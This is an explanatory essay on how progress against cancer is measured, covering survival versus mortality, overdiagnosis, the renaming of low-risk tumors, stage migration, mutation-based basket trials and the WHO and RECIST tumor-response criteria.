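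Critics answered that this comparison ignores real changes in how many people get cancer. If better treatment cuts the share of patients who die from 60% to 40%, but the number of patients rises from 1,000 to 1,500, deaths stay at 600 despite the improvement. Lichtenberg therefore reexamined the question with American and Australian data, controlling for changes in incidence, and found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, proposed dividing mortality by incidence for the same reason.

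Their correction works if the additional cases are real, but repeats the original error if they are harmless. In the example with the new scan, the ratio of deaths to cases falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although 600 people die either way. The correlation between survival and mortality is also less informative than it looks. Deaths roughly equal the number of cases multiplied by the share of patients who die, so when incidence is held constant, higher survival goes with lower mortality almost by arithmetic. The critics showed that a flat death rate can hide better treatment, but not that rising survival is evidence of better treatment.

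South Korea is the clearest case of overdiagnosis. The government started a national screening program for several common cancers in 1999, and many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. More than 40,000 people received the diagnosis in 2011, but only 300 to 400 a year died of the disease. Nearly all the patients had surgery, and most of them lost the whole thyroid and had to take replacement hormones for life. Five-year survival was close to 100%, among the highest in the world, but the death rate had not changed.

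Survival remains a good measure in a randomized trial of a treatment, as Welch and colleagues pointed out. Doctors diagnose the patients before assigning them to a treatment, so neither group has the advantage of earlier diagnosis or more harmless tumors.

### The replies to Bailar and Smith

NCI's leaders and many cancer doctors were furious about the 1986 article. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986) reports that NCI's Peter Greenwald had given 15 broadcast interviews about it by the day after publication. He mainly argued that mortality is slow to reflect progress. Of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982, the last year in the article, 18% had been diagnosed before 1972. Greenwald considered five-year survival the earlier indicator, because lower mortality had always followed survival gains in clinical trials, as in childhood and testicular cancers. James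 Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, added that the first results for chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery dated from 1976, too late for community doctors to have adopted it and affected deaths by 1982.

Replying to letters in the journal, Bailar and Smith wrote that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement by 1981 should have shown up in the figures for 1983. The main exception was breast cancer, which caused 9% of cancer deaths and was their critics' favorite example. Twelve more years of data supported Bailar and Smith. Bailar and Gornik found that the death rate was 2.7% higher in 1994 than in 1982, even though there had been plenty of time for the treatments Holland had in mind to work.

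Some colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer, since the rise in lung cancer deaths came from smoking and hid progress against other cancers. Without lung cancer, an 8% rise in the death rate since 1950 becomes a 13% fall. Bailar and Smith replied that anyone who leaves out lung cancer should also leave out stomach and cervical cancer, where deaths had fallen for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. With all three excluded, the death rate fell by less than 1%, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. Holland thought they should then also remove the other cancers that smoking causes, such as those of the esophagus, bladder and mouth.

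Holland's version is the fairer test of treatment because it tries to remove all changes that treatment did not cause. It does not show whether the country is closer to ending cancer deaths, because deaths from lung cancer count too. Much of the dispute came from using one number to judge both treatment and progress toward that goal.

Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected to combining age groups. Their letter to the journal showed that between 1950 and 1980 cancer mortality fell in every age group from 30 to 49 and rose in every older one. It fell 31% among people aged 30 to 34 and rose 21% among those aged 65 to 69. Bailar and Smith pointed out that these percentages don't show how many people were affected. The fall in the younger group was about 8 deaths per 100,000, and the rise in the older group was 125 per 100,000.

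Del Junco and Annegers also suspected that part of the rise among the old was not real, because doctors in 1950 had recorded some cancer deaths as "senility". So the death rate depends on diagnosis too, though much less than incidence does. Another correspondent, David Mann, suggested that as deaths from heart disease and stroke fell, more people lived long enough to die of cancer. Age adjustment removes much of this effect, but some remains if the people doctors save from heart attacks are unusually prone to cancer, as smokers are.

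### The fall since 1991

Bailar and Gornik reported that the US cancer death rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 in 1994. They expected the decline to continue because Americans had been smoking less for decades, but they still judged the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". Children were the main exception. Better treatment alone had cut their cancer death rates by about half since the 1970s. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 people who died of cancer in 1993 were children under 15, so even a complete cure for childhood cancer would barely have changed the national rate.

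The decline continued, and the cancer death rate fell 34% between 1991 and 2023, but how large a success that is depends partly on the starting year. Jemal and colleagues calculated that the cancer death rate among men in 2006 was 21% lower than in 1990 but only 11% lower than in 1970. If the war on cancer began with the 1971 law, the smaller figure is the appropriate one.

Survival has risen as well. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) gives a five-year relative survival of 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, up from about half in the mid-1970s. One of the society's researchers called this a "stunning victory". But the incidence of several common cancers is still increasing, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer.

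Overall survival has risen partly because the mix of cancers has changed. Suppose that 20% of patients have a cancer with 28% survival, about the current figure for lung cancer, and the rest have cancers with 80% survival. The overall rate is then about 70%. If people smoke less and the deadlier cancer falls to 10% of cases, the overall rate rises to about 75% without any improvement in treatment. Preventing those cases is an achievement, but people would see the higher survival rate and credit doctors with it.

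*Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the fall in mortality has averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991. It credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, without estimating how much each contributed. Slate Star Codex's *Cancer Progress* (2018) found that nearly everyone attributed most of the decline to prevention, and that any contribution from treatment was too small to see in the mortality data.

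The case for treatment has since become stronger. According to Siegel and colleagues, five-year survival for cancer that had already spread to distant organs rose from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. For myeloma, a blood cancer, it rose from 32% to 62%, and for metastatic melanoma from 16% to 35%. Overdiagnosis is a poor explanation for these gains, because metastatic cancer is seldom harmless. Better scans could explain some of them. When a scan reveals a tiny metastasis, the patient is counted in the "distant" group instead of the "regional" group. Such patients are healthier than the average for the "distant" group, so they raise its survival rate. It seems unlikely that this alone doubled survival, but we can't tell from these figures how much treatment contributed.

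### A blood test judged by late-stage diagnoses

People who run screening trials face the problem Greenwald raised, because they may have to wait many years to count enough deaths. NHS-Galleri, a trial in England's National Health Service, used a faster measure to evaluate Galleri, a blood test that looks for chemical patterns typical of tumor DNA and predicts where in the body the cancer is. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. GRAIL, which makes the test, paid for the trial and helped design and analyze it.

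The researchers drew blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77, and most returned for two more annual samples. A laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. The main measure was the rate of stage III and stage IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. At stage III a tumor has typically grown into nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and at stage IV it has reached distant organs.

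The researchers chose this measure with overdiagnosis in mind. A test that finds many harmless tumors will increase the number of early-stage diagnoses and lower the *share* of cancers that doctors find late. It will lower the *rate* of late-stage cancer per 100,000 people only if it also finds dangerous cancers before they spread.

| Diagnoses during the trial | Tested group | Comparison group |
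|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV, 12 types (main measure) | 706 | 688 |
| Stage IV, 12 types | 342 | 397 |
| Stage I or II, 12 types | 647 | 559 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 |
| Cancers found in an emergency | 225 | 286 |

Late-stage cancer was 3% more common in the tested group, with a confidence interval from 8% less common to 14% more common. The planners had projected a reduction of about 20%, which is outside that interval, so bad luck alone does not explain the miss. Stage IV diagnoses were 14% lower, with an interval from 26% lower to no difference, but stage III diagnoses rose by more than stage IV diagnoses fell. The trial would have looked like a success if its main measure had been early-stage diagnoses or emergency diagnoses.

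Sasieni and colleagues suggest that some people in the tested group received a stage III diagnosis for a cancer that would otherwise have been found later, at stage IV. That would be a benefit, but the main measure doesn't count it. The reduction in stage IV diagnoses also grew with each round of testing, from 9% in the first to 26% in the third. However, the researchers had decided in advance to treat all other results as descriptive if the main measure failed, which protects against the selective reporting that Bailar and Smith complained about. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, quotes the editorial published with the results, which gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

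Doctors also diagnosed 237 more cancers in the tested group. If lead time explains the difference, the comparison group should catch up over the next few years as its hidden cancers cause symptoms, but the gap will remain if the test finds harmless cancers. The researchers think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because aggressive tumors shed more DNA into the blood and because, in earlier studies, patients with a positive test did not live unusually long. They plan to analyze overdiagnosis separately. They will also compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, but the trial may be too small to detect a difference.

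Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that the test caught about 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood sample, ranging from 89% of liver and bile duct cancers to 2.5% of melanomas. Of the 1,801 positive results, 52% led to a cancer diagnosis. These figures measure how well the test finds cancer, but they don't show whether finding it helped anyone.

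### What the death rate leaves out

A death rate does not measure how well people live. Relieving pain does not change it, and a child cured of leukemia but left with lasting damage counts the same as one who recovers completely. Jan van Eys, a pediatric oncologist, raised the problem of lasting damage in a letter about the 1986 article. He wrote that victory in his own field was often "a Pyrrhic one" because of second cancers and the physical and developmental harm that treatment causes. After the Senate asked NCI how to measure progress, a committee recommended in 1990 considering quality of life along with mortality, incidence and survival, according to Bailar and Gornik. The committee also wanted to track advances in knowledge and early signs of change, such as falling tobacco use.

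The age-adjusted rate may also hardly change when a treatment postpones deaths. If a drug lets people live to 75 instead of dying of cancer at 70, their deaths are counted in an older age group. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, therefore suggested counting the years of life that people lose before age 65. By their calculation, the loss from cancer fell by 4.1% between 1979 and 1984, a period when Bailar and Smith saw no progress. Bailar and Smith objected that this measure values some lives less than others and gives no value to preventing a death at 70, and they thought the public should have to accept those implications first. The objection is fair, but their own measure also involves a value judgment, since it counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5.

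An effective program may take decades to reduce mortality. Greenwald told The Cancer Letter that lung cancer deaths among white men had recently begun to fall, about 30 years after smoking began to decline in 1953. An official who judged anti-smoking campaigns by deaths alone would have seen little benefit for most of that time.

When the death rate finally changes, medicine may have had little to do with it. In another letter about the article, World Health Organization staff reported that stomach cancer deaths in 28 developed countries fell by 45% among men and 58% among women between 1960 and 1980. The most likely explanation was that people had changed what they ate and how they prepared it, for reasons unrelated to cancer.

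## Deciding what counts as cancer and which cancers belong together

Cancer incidence, survival and mortality figures all depend on which growths doctors call cancer when they examine the cells. In a hypothetical country, 100 people a year are diagnosed with thyroid cancer, and 80 of them are alive five years later. Pathologists then decide that 20 of these tumors, which never kill anyone, are not cancer. Incidence falls by a fifth, and five-year survival falls from 80% to 75% because 20 survivors no longer count as cancer patients. The same number of people die as before, but a health minister would seem to have made great progress if the goal was lower incidence and to have failed if it was better survival.

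### Where cancer begins

Pathologists made a change of this kind in 2016 for a thyroid tumor with a clear boundary, usually a capsule. They had been calling it cancer because its cell nuclei look like those of papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type. *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) describes how 24 pathologists from seven countries reviewed old cases to see how dangerous the tumor was. All 109 patients whose tumors had not invaded anything were alive and free of disease after a median of 13 years. Surgeons had removed only one lobe of the thyroid in 67 of them, and none had received radioactive iodine, which destroys leftover thyroid tissue. Of another 101 patients, whose tumors had grown into the capsule or blood vessels, 12 had signs of remaining or returning disease and two died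 of it, although most of this group had received more aggressive treatment.

The pathologists renamed the noninvasive tumor "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP, which leaves out the word "carcinoma". They expected the change to affect more than 45,000 patients a year.

The true risk could be above zero even though none of the 109 patients had a bad outcome. If the risk were $p$, the chance of seeing no bad outcome would be $(1-p)^{109}$, which drops below 5% only when $p$ is above about 2.7%. The study also admitted only patients with at least ten years of follow-up and no radioactive iodine, so it may have missed some whose disease came back early. But earlier reports also found few recurrences. Of 352 well-documented cases, two had recurred, and in one of those the surgeon had not removed the whole tumor.

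Patients still need the first operation before their tumor can be given the new name. *Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* explains that surgeons have to remove the lobe to rule out an invasive cancer. A pathologist then has to examine the tumor's edge thoroughly, because missing a single point of invasion would put a patient from the riskier group in the safe one. Nikiforov and colleagues' reviewers found invasion in six of the 138 tumors that hospitals had submitted as noninvasive.

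Patients with NIFTP can avoid further surgery, radioactive iodine and the belief that they have had cancer. In *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment*, none of 70 patients received radioactive iodine, but 34 had already had the whole thyroid removed in their first operation. *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm*, a study of 1,185 patients, found that about one in twenty people with NIFTP also had a true cancer elsewhere in the thyroid. These cancers were usually tiny, and none of those on record required more extensive surgery. Doctors have not settled how long to follow NIFTP patients, according to *Hemithyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer*.

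Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a harder case. It consists of abnormal cells in the milk ducts of the breast that have not broken through the duct wall. *De-escalation of breast surgery for early stage breast cancer* (Murata, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that DCIS makes up 20% to 30% of new breast cancer diagnoses worldwide, now that mammograms are common. Without treatment, about 20% to 40% of cases become invasive within ten years, according to *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*. That risk is far higher than for NIFTP, but most women with DCIS have surgery even though most would go at least a decade without invasive cancer if they were not treated.

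A Danish study, *The long-term psychosocial consequences of screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ*, found that women with DCIS suffered about as much in the long term as women with invasive breast cancer. It argues that a name without "cancer" might reduce that suffering and make it easier to choose less treatment. The main argument against renaming DCIS is that the diagnosis is often incomplete, because a biopsy needle takes only a sample. *Ductal carcinoma in situ* cites reports that doctors miss an invasive cancer in up to 26% of cases. A woman who hears that she does not have cancer might also skip the mammograms that would reveal one later.

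Researchers are testing whether women with low-risk DCIS can safely do without immediate surgery. The American COMET trial randomly assigned 995 women to standard treatment, which starts with surgery, or to monitoring. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* gives the results after two years, when 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitored group had been diagnosed with invasive cancer in the same breast. Monitoring therefore met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard treatment.

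Surgeons find hidden invasive cancers when they operate, while in the monitored group such cancers may go unnoticed for years, so the trial does not show that monitoring prevents cancer. Thorat (2025) adds in *COMETgazing* that the median time for DCIS to become invasive in an earlier trial was 4.9 years, so two years is too short to see most of the progression. He also suspects that some invasive cancers are overdiagnosed. Many women did not follow their assignment, and only a little over half of the surgery group had an operation.

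LORETTA, a Japanese trial that gave women with low-risk DCIS the hormone drug tamoxifen instead of surgery, was less encouraging. The estimated rate of invasive cancer after five years was 9.8% (confidence interval 5.2% to 16.1%), above the 7% limit the researchers had set. They ended the trial early, although no one had died of breast cancer. Because LORETTA had no comparison group, it cannot show how many of these cancers surgery would have prevented. LORD, a European trial that is still running, will compare monitoring with surgery at ten years and should provide more evidence about progression than either trial.

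Monitoring has been studied for much longer in prostate cancer. Pathologists grade prostate tumors by how disordered the tissue looks, and the lowest Gleason score they normally give is 6. According to *Does prostate acinar adenocarcinoma with Gleason Score 3 + 3 = 6*, fewer than 3% of men with low-risk tumors of this grade die of prostate cancer within 10 to 15 years, with or without treatment. In the British ProtecT trial, 1,643 men with cancer confined to the prostate, about three quarters of them with a score of 6, agreed to be randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years, 3.1% of the monitored men had died of prostate cancer, compared with 2.2% after surgery and 2.9% after radiotherapy, differences that could be due to chance. But the cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, about twice the rate in the other groups, and most of the monitored men eventually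 had treatment.

Burke (2022), in *Gleason 6 prostate cancer*, describes a proposal to rename Gleason 6 tumors "indolent lesions of epithelial origin", in the hope that men would be less afraid and refuse treatment they don't need. Opponents answer that the cells share molecular changes with those of higher-grade tumors and can grow beyond the prostate. *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* also reports that about 20% of men whose biopsy shows the lowest grade have higher-grade cancer that the needle missed. Some critics wanted to wait for more data from poorer countries, but Vickers, Berlin and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to X. Farré et al*, see no reason to keep a harmful label in the meantime.

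None of these trials tested the effect of renaming a tumor. Doctors can monitor a tumor and still call it cancer, as they do with many prostate tumors. Renaming helps only if the word "cancer" itself leads to unnecessary treatment, which is plausible but poorly studied. Pathologists have dropped cancer terms for some growths of the cervix and bladder, but *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication* found little research on what happened to patients afterward.

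Biology alone does not determine which tumors count as cancer. Most of the NIFTP tumors that Nikiforov and colleagues tested had the kind of mutation that drives tumor growth, but the group stopped calling them cancer because they so rarely did harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer* (2019) describes how philosophers disagree about such cases. Schwartz argues that slow, early growths are risk factors for disease rather than disease, since they are common at a given age and do not yet impair anything. As many as half of men over 60 have such growths in the prostate. Reid replies that diagnosis itself is partly a matter of weighing risks and benefits. The thyroid decision fits Reid's view better. If a diagnosis is partly a decision about treatment, it makes sense for the threshold for calling something cancer to differ between a thyroid tumor whose risk is close to zero and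 a breast lesion that often progresses.

### How better scans can raise survival in every stage

Doctors also sort cancers by stage, and researchers compare survival within each stage, assuming that patients in the same stage are alike. In an invented example, three patients are in each of two stages, and a new scan finds a hidden metastasis in one of the six.

| | Early stage: years lived | Average | Late stage: years lived | Average | Average of all six |
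|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scan | 10, 9, 5 | 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| New scan | 10, 9 | 9.5 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 2.75 | 5 |

Average survival rises in both groups, although every patient lives as long as before, because the reclassified patient survived for less time than the early-stage average but longer than the late-stage average. This is called stage migration or the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states.

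Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found the effect in real patients. People with lung cancer who began treatment in 1977 had better six-month survival than those treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964, both overall and in each of the three main stages. The later patients had also had many new kinds of scan. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted everyone by symptoms, which a scan cannot change, the earlier and later patients survived about equally well. Stage migration cannot change overall survival, because it only moves patients between groups. The overall improvement came from earlier detection, which meant that survival was counted from an earlier point in the disease.

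A change in how pathologists read slides has the same effect. *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon (2005)* describes a pathologist who reread biopsy slides from 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992 and, using later standards, gave many of the tumors higher grades. After adjustment for grade, prostate cancer mortality appeared 28% lower with the new readings than with the old ones, although the men and their outcomes were the same.

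New categories can still be better than the old ones. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* reports that applying a revised edition of the international staging rules to patients with cancer of the esophagus changed the stage of 11.9% of them and shifted the survival figures for early-stage disease. The revised stages also predicted survival more accurately. A doctor advising a patient should use the new edition, but a researcher comparing decades has to apply one edition to everybody or compare all patients regardless of stage.

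The effect can also make an ineffective rule look useful. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* examines a quality standard that judges lung cancer surgery by how thoroughly surgeons check the lymph nodes. A more thorough check finds more small metastases and moves those patients to a later stage. Survival rates then rise in both the earlier and the later stage, which supporters can cite as evidence that the standard works. Recent studies of early-stage patients as a whole, which stage migration cannot distort, have not shown that a more thorough check helps them live longer.

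### Grouping by organ or by mutation

Doctors have traditionally grouped cancers by the organ where they start. But cancer drugs increasingly target a particular molecular change, and the same change can occur in tumors of the lung, thyroid and bowel. A basket trial tests a drug in patients who share the change it targets, whatever organ their cancer started in. The premise is that whether the drug works depends more on the change than on the organ.

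TRK fusions are the best case for this approach. They arise when the gene for a TRK protein, which passes on growth signals, joins part of another gene and produces a protein that signals constantly. They occur in most cases of a few rare cancers and in a tiny fraction of cases of common ones. In 2018 Alexander Drilon and colleagues published results for larotrectinib, which blocks TRK proteins, in 55 patients aged four months to 76 years. The patients had 17 types of cancer, about three patients per type on average, so separate trials for each organ would have been nearly impossible. By independent review, tumors shrank enough to count as a response in 75% of patients, and 71% of those responses were continuing a year later.

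The trials had no control group, but advanced tumors rarely shrink that much without treatment. The US drug regulator approved larotrectinib in November 2018 for solid tumors with a TRK fusion, regardless of organ. It had first approved a drug on this basis in 2017, the immunotherapy pembrolizumab for tumors with a defect in DNA repair.

Results for BRAF, another gene in the growth-signaling system, are less consistent. A mutation called V600 keeps the gene's protein switched on in about half of melanomas and about a tenth of colorectal cancers. The table compares how often drugs that block the protein shrank tumors in trials led by Paul Chapman (melanoma), David Hyman (lung cancer) and Scott Kopetz (colorectal cancer).

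| Cancer with a BRAF V600 mutation | Treatment | Patients assessed | Tumor shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Vemurafenib | 219 | 48% |
| Lung | Vemurafenib | 19 | 42% |
| Colorectal | Vemurafenib | 21 | 5% |
| Colorectal | Encorafenib and cetuximab | 113 | 20% |

Vemurafenib blocks the same mutant protein, BRAF, in each organ, but laboratory studies in 2012 showed that blocking it in colorectal cancer cells activates EGFR, a protein on the cell surface that restarts the growth signal by another route. Melanoma cells have little EGFR. Colorectal cancer patients who took a BRAF drug with cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, lived a median of 8.4 months, compared with 5.4 months for patients who took cetuximab with chemotherapy.

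In a trial with equal numbers of melanoma and colorectal cancer patients, vemurafenib would have shrunk tumors in about 26% of them, a rate far too low for melanoma and far too high for colorectal cancer. In 2022, the regulator approved a pair of BRAF-pathway drugs for solid tumors with the V600E mutation in any organ, but excluded colorectal cancer, so doctors need to know both the mutation and the organ.

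According to *Bioinformatics for precision medicine in oncology*, the French SHIVA trial aimed to show that matching drugs to molecular changes, regardless of organ, would improve patients' outcomes. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients* reports that eight centers enrolled 741 patients whose standard treatments had failed. Of these, 195 had a suitable molecular change and entered the randomized part, where 99 received a matched drug and 96 received whatever their doctor chose. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 2.3 months in the matched group and 2.0 months in the other group. The hazard ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.19, so the trial found no clear difference. The investigators advised against using these drugs outside their approved purposes except in trials.

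Patients could switch groups when their cancer grew, and a later analysis compared how long each treatment had worked for the 95 who did. The second treatment worked at least 30% longer than the first for 37% of those who switched to a matched drug, compared with 61% of those who switched away from one.

Defenders of molecular matching say SHIVA used poor matches. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* notes that many of the matches had little biological rationale and that about 80% of patients received a single hormone drug or a drug against one signaling pathway. This defense is reasonable, but it narrows the claim for molecular matching. SHIVA's planners had picked changes that other evidence linked to each drug, and those links did not carry over to new organs well enough to help. After SHIVA, someone who proposes a new molecular group has to show that the change drives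 the tumor, that the drug blocks it, and that cells in that organ cannot easily get around the block.

### One disease, 200 diseases or thousands

Cancers do not fit well into a single hierarchy like the one biologists use to sort animals into species and families. The philosopher Anya Plutynski (2015), in *Cancer*, starts from the intuitive view that science succeeds by discovering natural kinds, each with its own essence or cause, and arranging them in such a hierarchy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tumors from the same organ can differ genetically more than tumors from different organs do, so the genetic groups cut across the organ groups. Some head and neck cancers, for example, come from a virus and others from smoking, and the two have different mutations. The virus also causes cervical cancer, so a vaccine researcher might reasonably group some throat cancers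 with cervical cancers, while a surgeon would group them with other throat cancers.

The usual count of more than 200 cancers comes from sorting them by organ and cell type. Sorting them by cause could yield hundreds or thousands of types, according to the encyclopedia, depending on how finely the causes are divided. There's no obvious place to stop dividing, because mutations differ even within a single tumor, and the order in which they occur can affect the outcome.

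Some philosophers still think that cancer is a natural kind. Khalidi argues that damage to a few protective genes gives cancers their shared abilities, such as growing without a signal to do so and avoiding cell death. The encyclopedia objects that aging skin contains many cells with as much damage to these genes as a breast tumor, and most of them are shed without causing disease. Lange, by contrast, argues that molecular subtypes are replacing "breast cancer" and "lung cancer" and that medicine is doing away with diseases as natural kinds.

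The medical evidence supports the view that the best way to group cancers depends on the purpose, but whether a grouping serves that purpose is a matter of fact. Putting BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer in the same category as melanoma could not have made it respond to vemurafenib. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, overlapping classifications are not a problem if each one helps to predict or explain. Researchers also can't divide cancers too finely, because they need enough patients in each group to learn from it. If Drilon and colleagues had studied their 17 cancer types as 17 separate diseases, they would have learned almost nothing about any of them.

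The philosopher Harold Kincaid, whom the encyclopedia quotes, points out that scientists make progress without exact criteria for a cancerous cell. But a person who sets a target needs a rule for what to count, even if the rule is somewhat arbitrary.

"Cure cancer" can therefore be one goal or many, depending on the work. For a tobacco campaign it is close to a single goal, since smoking causes cancer in many organs. Drug developers face many goals, and 200 is only a rough count. Larotrectinib covered a small share of cases in each of 17 cancer types, while colorectal cancer with a BRAF mutation needed its own drug combination. The list of cancers also changes while people work on it. No one in 1971 could have planned a trial for TRK fusions, and some thyroid tumors that counted as cancer in 2015 no longer do.

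Doctors will probably revise the staging rules more than once and rename more low-risk tumors before 2047, the target year for the Moonshot's goal. These changes alone could determine whether a decades-long target for incidence or for survival by stage is met, unless statisticians also keep counting by the old rules. A target for deaths is much safer, because the tumors doctors are most willing to stop calling cancer hardly ever kill.

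## Measuring treatment early: tumor shrinkage and delayed progression

A country can set a target for cancer deaths because it can wait decades for the result. A doctor who gives a patient a new drug has to decide within weeks whether to continue it, and a company has to decide within a year or two whether to pay for a large trial. Both usually check whether tumors have shrunk.

Doctors long judged tumor shrinkage by their own standards. Zubrod (1960), reporting on a trial of two early chemotherapy drugs, complained that clinicians made widely varying claims about the same drug, partly because they used different criteria. Most chemotherapy drugs were so toxic that their harm could easily outweigh a small benefit, so one aim of the trial was to develop numerical measures of a drug's effect on tumors.

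### The sphere experiment

In the 1970s, doctors often measured a tumor by feeling for its edges and holding a ruler or caliper over the lump. Moertel and Hanley (1976), in *The Effect of Measurement Error on the Results of Therapeutic Trials*, tested how accurately doctors could do this. They agreed that the ultimate aim of treatment was longer survival, but thought survival was too slow a measure of whether a new drug had any effect on tumors, especially as patients often went on to try other treatments.

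They laid 12 solid spheres, from 1.8 to 14.5 centimeters across, on a soft mattress and covered them with foam rubber. The foam was half an inch thick over the six smaller spheres, to imitate skin, and an inch and a half thick over the larger ones, to imitate the abdominal wall. Sixteen experienced cancer physicians then measured every sphere through the foam. The set included two pairs of same-sized spheres, which showed how consistently each physician measured.

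Researchers often express a tumor's size as its longest diameter multiplied by the widest diameter at right angles to it, which gives a rough area. Multiplying the diameters magnifies measurement errors. One physician measured the smallest sphere at 1.3 centimeters across and another measured the same sphere at 1.7, which makes the first area 42% smaller than the second.

A later review, *Response assessment after induction chemotherapy for head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, reports that measurements of identical spheres differed by at least 25% in a quarter of cases, but by at least 50% in only 6.8%. Doctors who counted a 25% reduction as a response would therefore see many responses to drugs that did nothing. With a cut-off of 50%, false responses were rare enough to accept.

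Fournier, de Geus-Oei and colleagues (2022), in *Twenty Years On*, point out that Moertel and Hanley wanted to find a change in tumor size large enough to trust, not one that predicted long-term benefit. Moertel and Hanley's experiment had no patients, so it could not show whether someone whose tumor shrinks by 50% lives longer than someone whose tumor shrinks by 40%. It probably also understated the measurement error, because real tumors are irregular and harder to reach, and patients are seldom "as immobile and compliant as a mattress".

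### From the WHO criteria to RECIST

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together delegates from both sides of the Cold War in 1977 and 1979 to agree on how to report the results of cancer treatment. *Reporting Results of Cancer Treatment* (Miller, Hoogstraten and colleagues, 1981) published the resulting criteria. A "partial response" required the total area of the measured tumors to fall by at least 50%, confirmed by a second measurement at least four weeks later. Some groups had been reporting smaller reductions as responses, but Miller and colleagues rejected these as too imprecise, citing the sphere experiment.

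Miller and colleagues were less strict about growth. They counted a 25% increase in any one measurable tumor as progression and gave no reason for choosing that number. In the sphere experiment, measurements of identical objects had differed by that much a quarter of the time. A patient with several tumors also had several chances of a false alarm. They did add that the 25% figure need not affect how doctors managed the patient.

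Research groups and drug companies then modified the WHO criteria in their own ways, so the same treatment could look effective under one version and ineffective under another. In 2000, an international working group published a replacement called RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors), based on data from more than 4,600 trial patients. RECIST measured one diameter per tumor instead of two. *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours* (Eisenhauer, Therasse et al., 2009) revised it using data from more than 6,500 patients, and this version is still the standard in trials.

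Under the revised rules, doctors choose up to five "target" tumors before treatment, at most two in any organ, and add up their longest diameters. If the sum is 100 mm, it must fall to 70 mm to count as a partial response. A fall to 71 mm and a rise to 119 mm both count as "stable disease".

Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, a shrinking tumor loses a larger percentage of its volume than of its diameter. A spherical tumor that shrinks to 70% of its original diameter keeps 0.7³, or about 34%, of its volume, and this 66% loss counts as a response. A tumor that shrinks to 71% of its diameter does not count as a response, although it has lost about 64% of its volume.

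The table shows what the WHO and RECIST cut-offs mean for a single spherical tumor.

| Cut-off | Change in diameter | Change in area | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO partial response | −29% | −50% | −65% |
| RECIST partial response | −30% | −51% | −66% |
| WHO progression | +12% | +25% | +40% |
| RECIST progression | +20% | +44% | +73% |

The switch from WHO to RECIST rules hardly affected what counts as a response, but tumors now have to grow much more to count as progression. If a tumor's diameter grows by 2% a week, it reaches the WHO cut-off in about six weeks and the RECIST cut-off in about nine. Anyone who compares a recent trial with one from the 1980s may therefore credit the newer drug with a three-week delay in progression that came from the change in rules.

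Measuring tumors on scans is more precise than measuring them by touch, but readers still disagree. According to Fournier and colleagues, two readers' sums of tumor diameters for the same patient can differ by up to about 20%, and readers choose different target tumors in 21% to 33% of cases. In one group of 39 patients, two readers put 30% in different response categories. The shape of tumors adds to the error. In *Tumor Volume Measurement Errors of RECIST Studied With Ellipsoids*, Levine, Galloway and colleagues calculated how well one diameter predicts the volume of a tumor shaped like an egg or a lentil. The diameters of two such tumors have to differ by a factor of at least 1.2 before one can be 95% confident that one tumor is larger than the other. RECIST's cut-off for progression is also 1.2, which leaves no margin for the readers' errors.

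Sorting patients into a few categories also discards information, but perhaps little that helps predict survival. Fournier and colleagues cite two analyses, of about 2,100 and 1,500 patients, which tested whether the exact change in tumor size predicted survival better than the categories did. The improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

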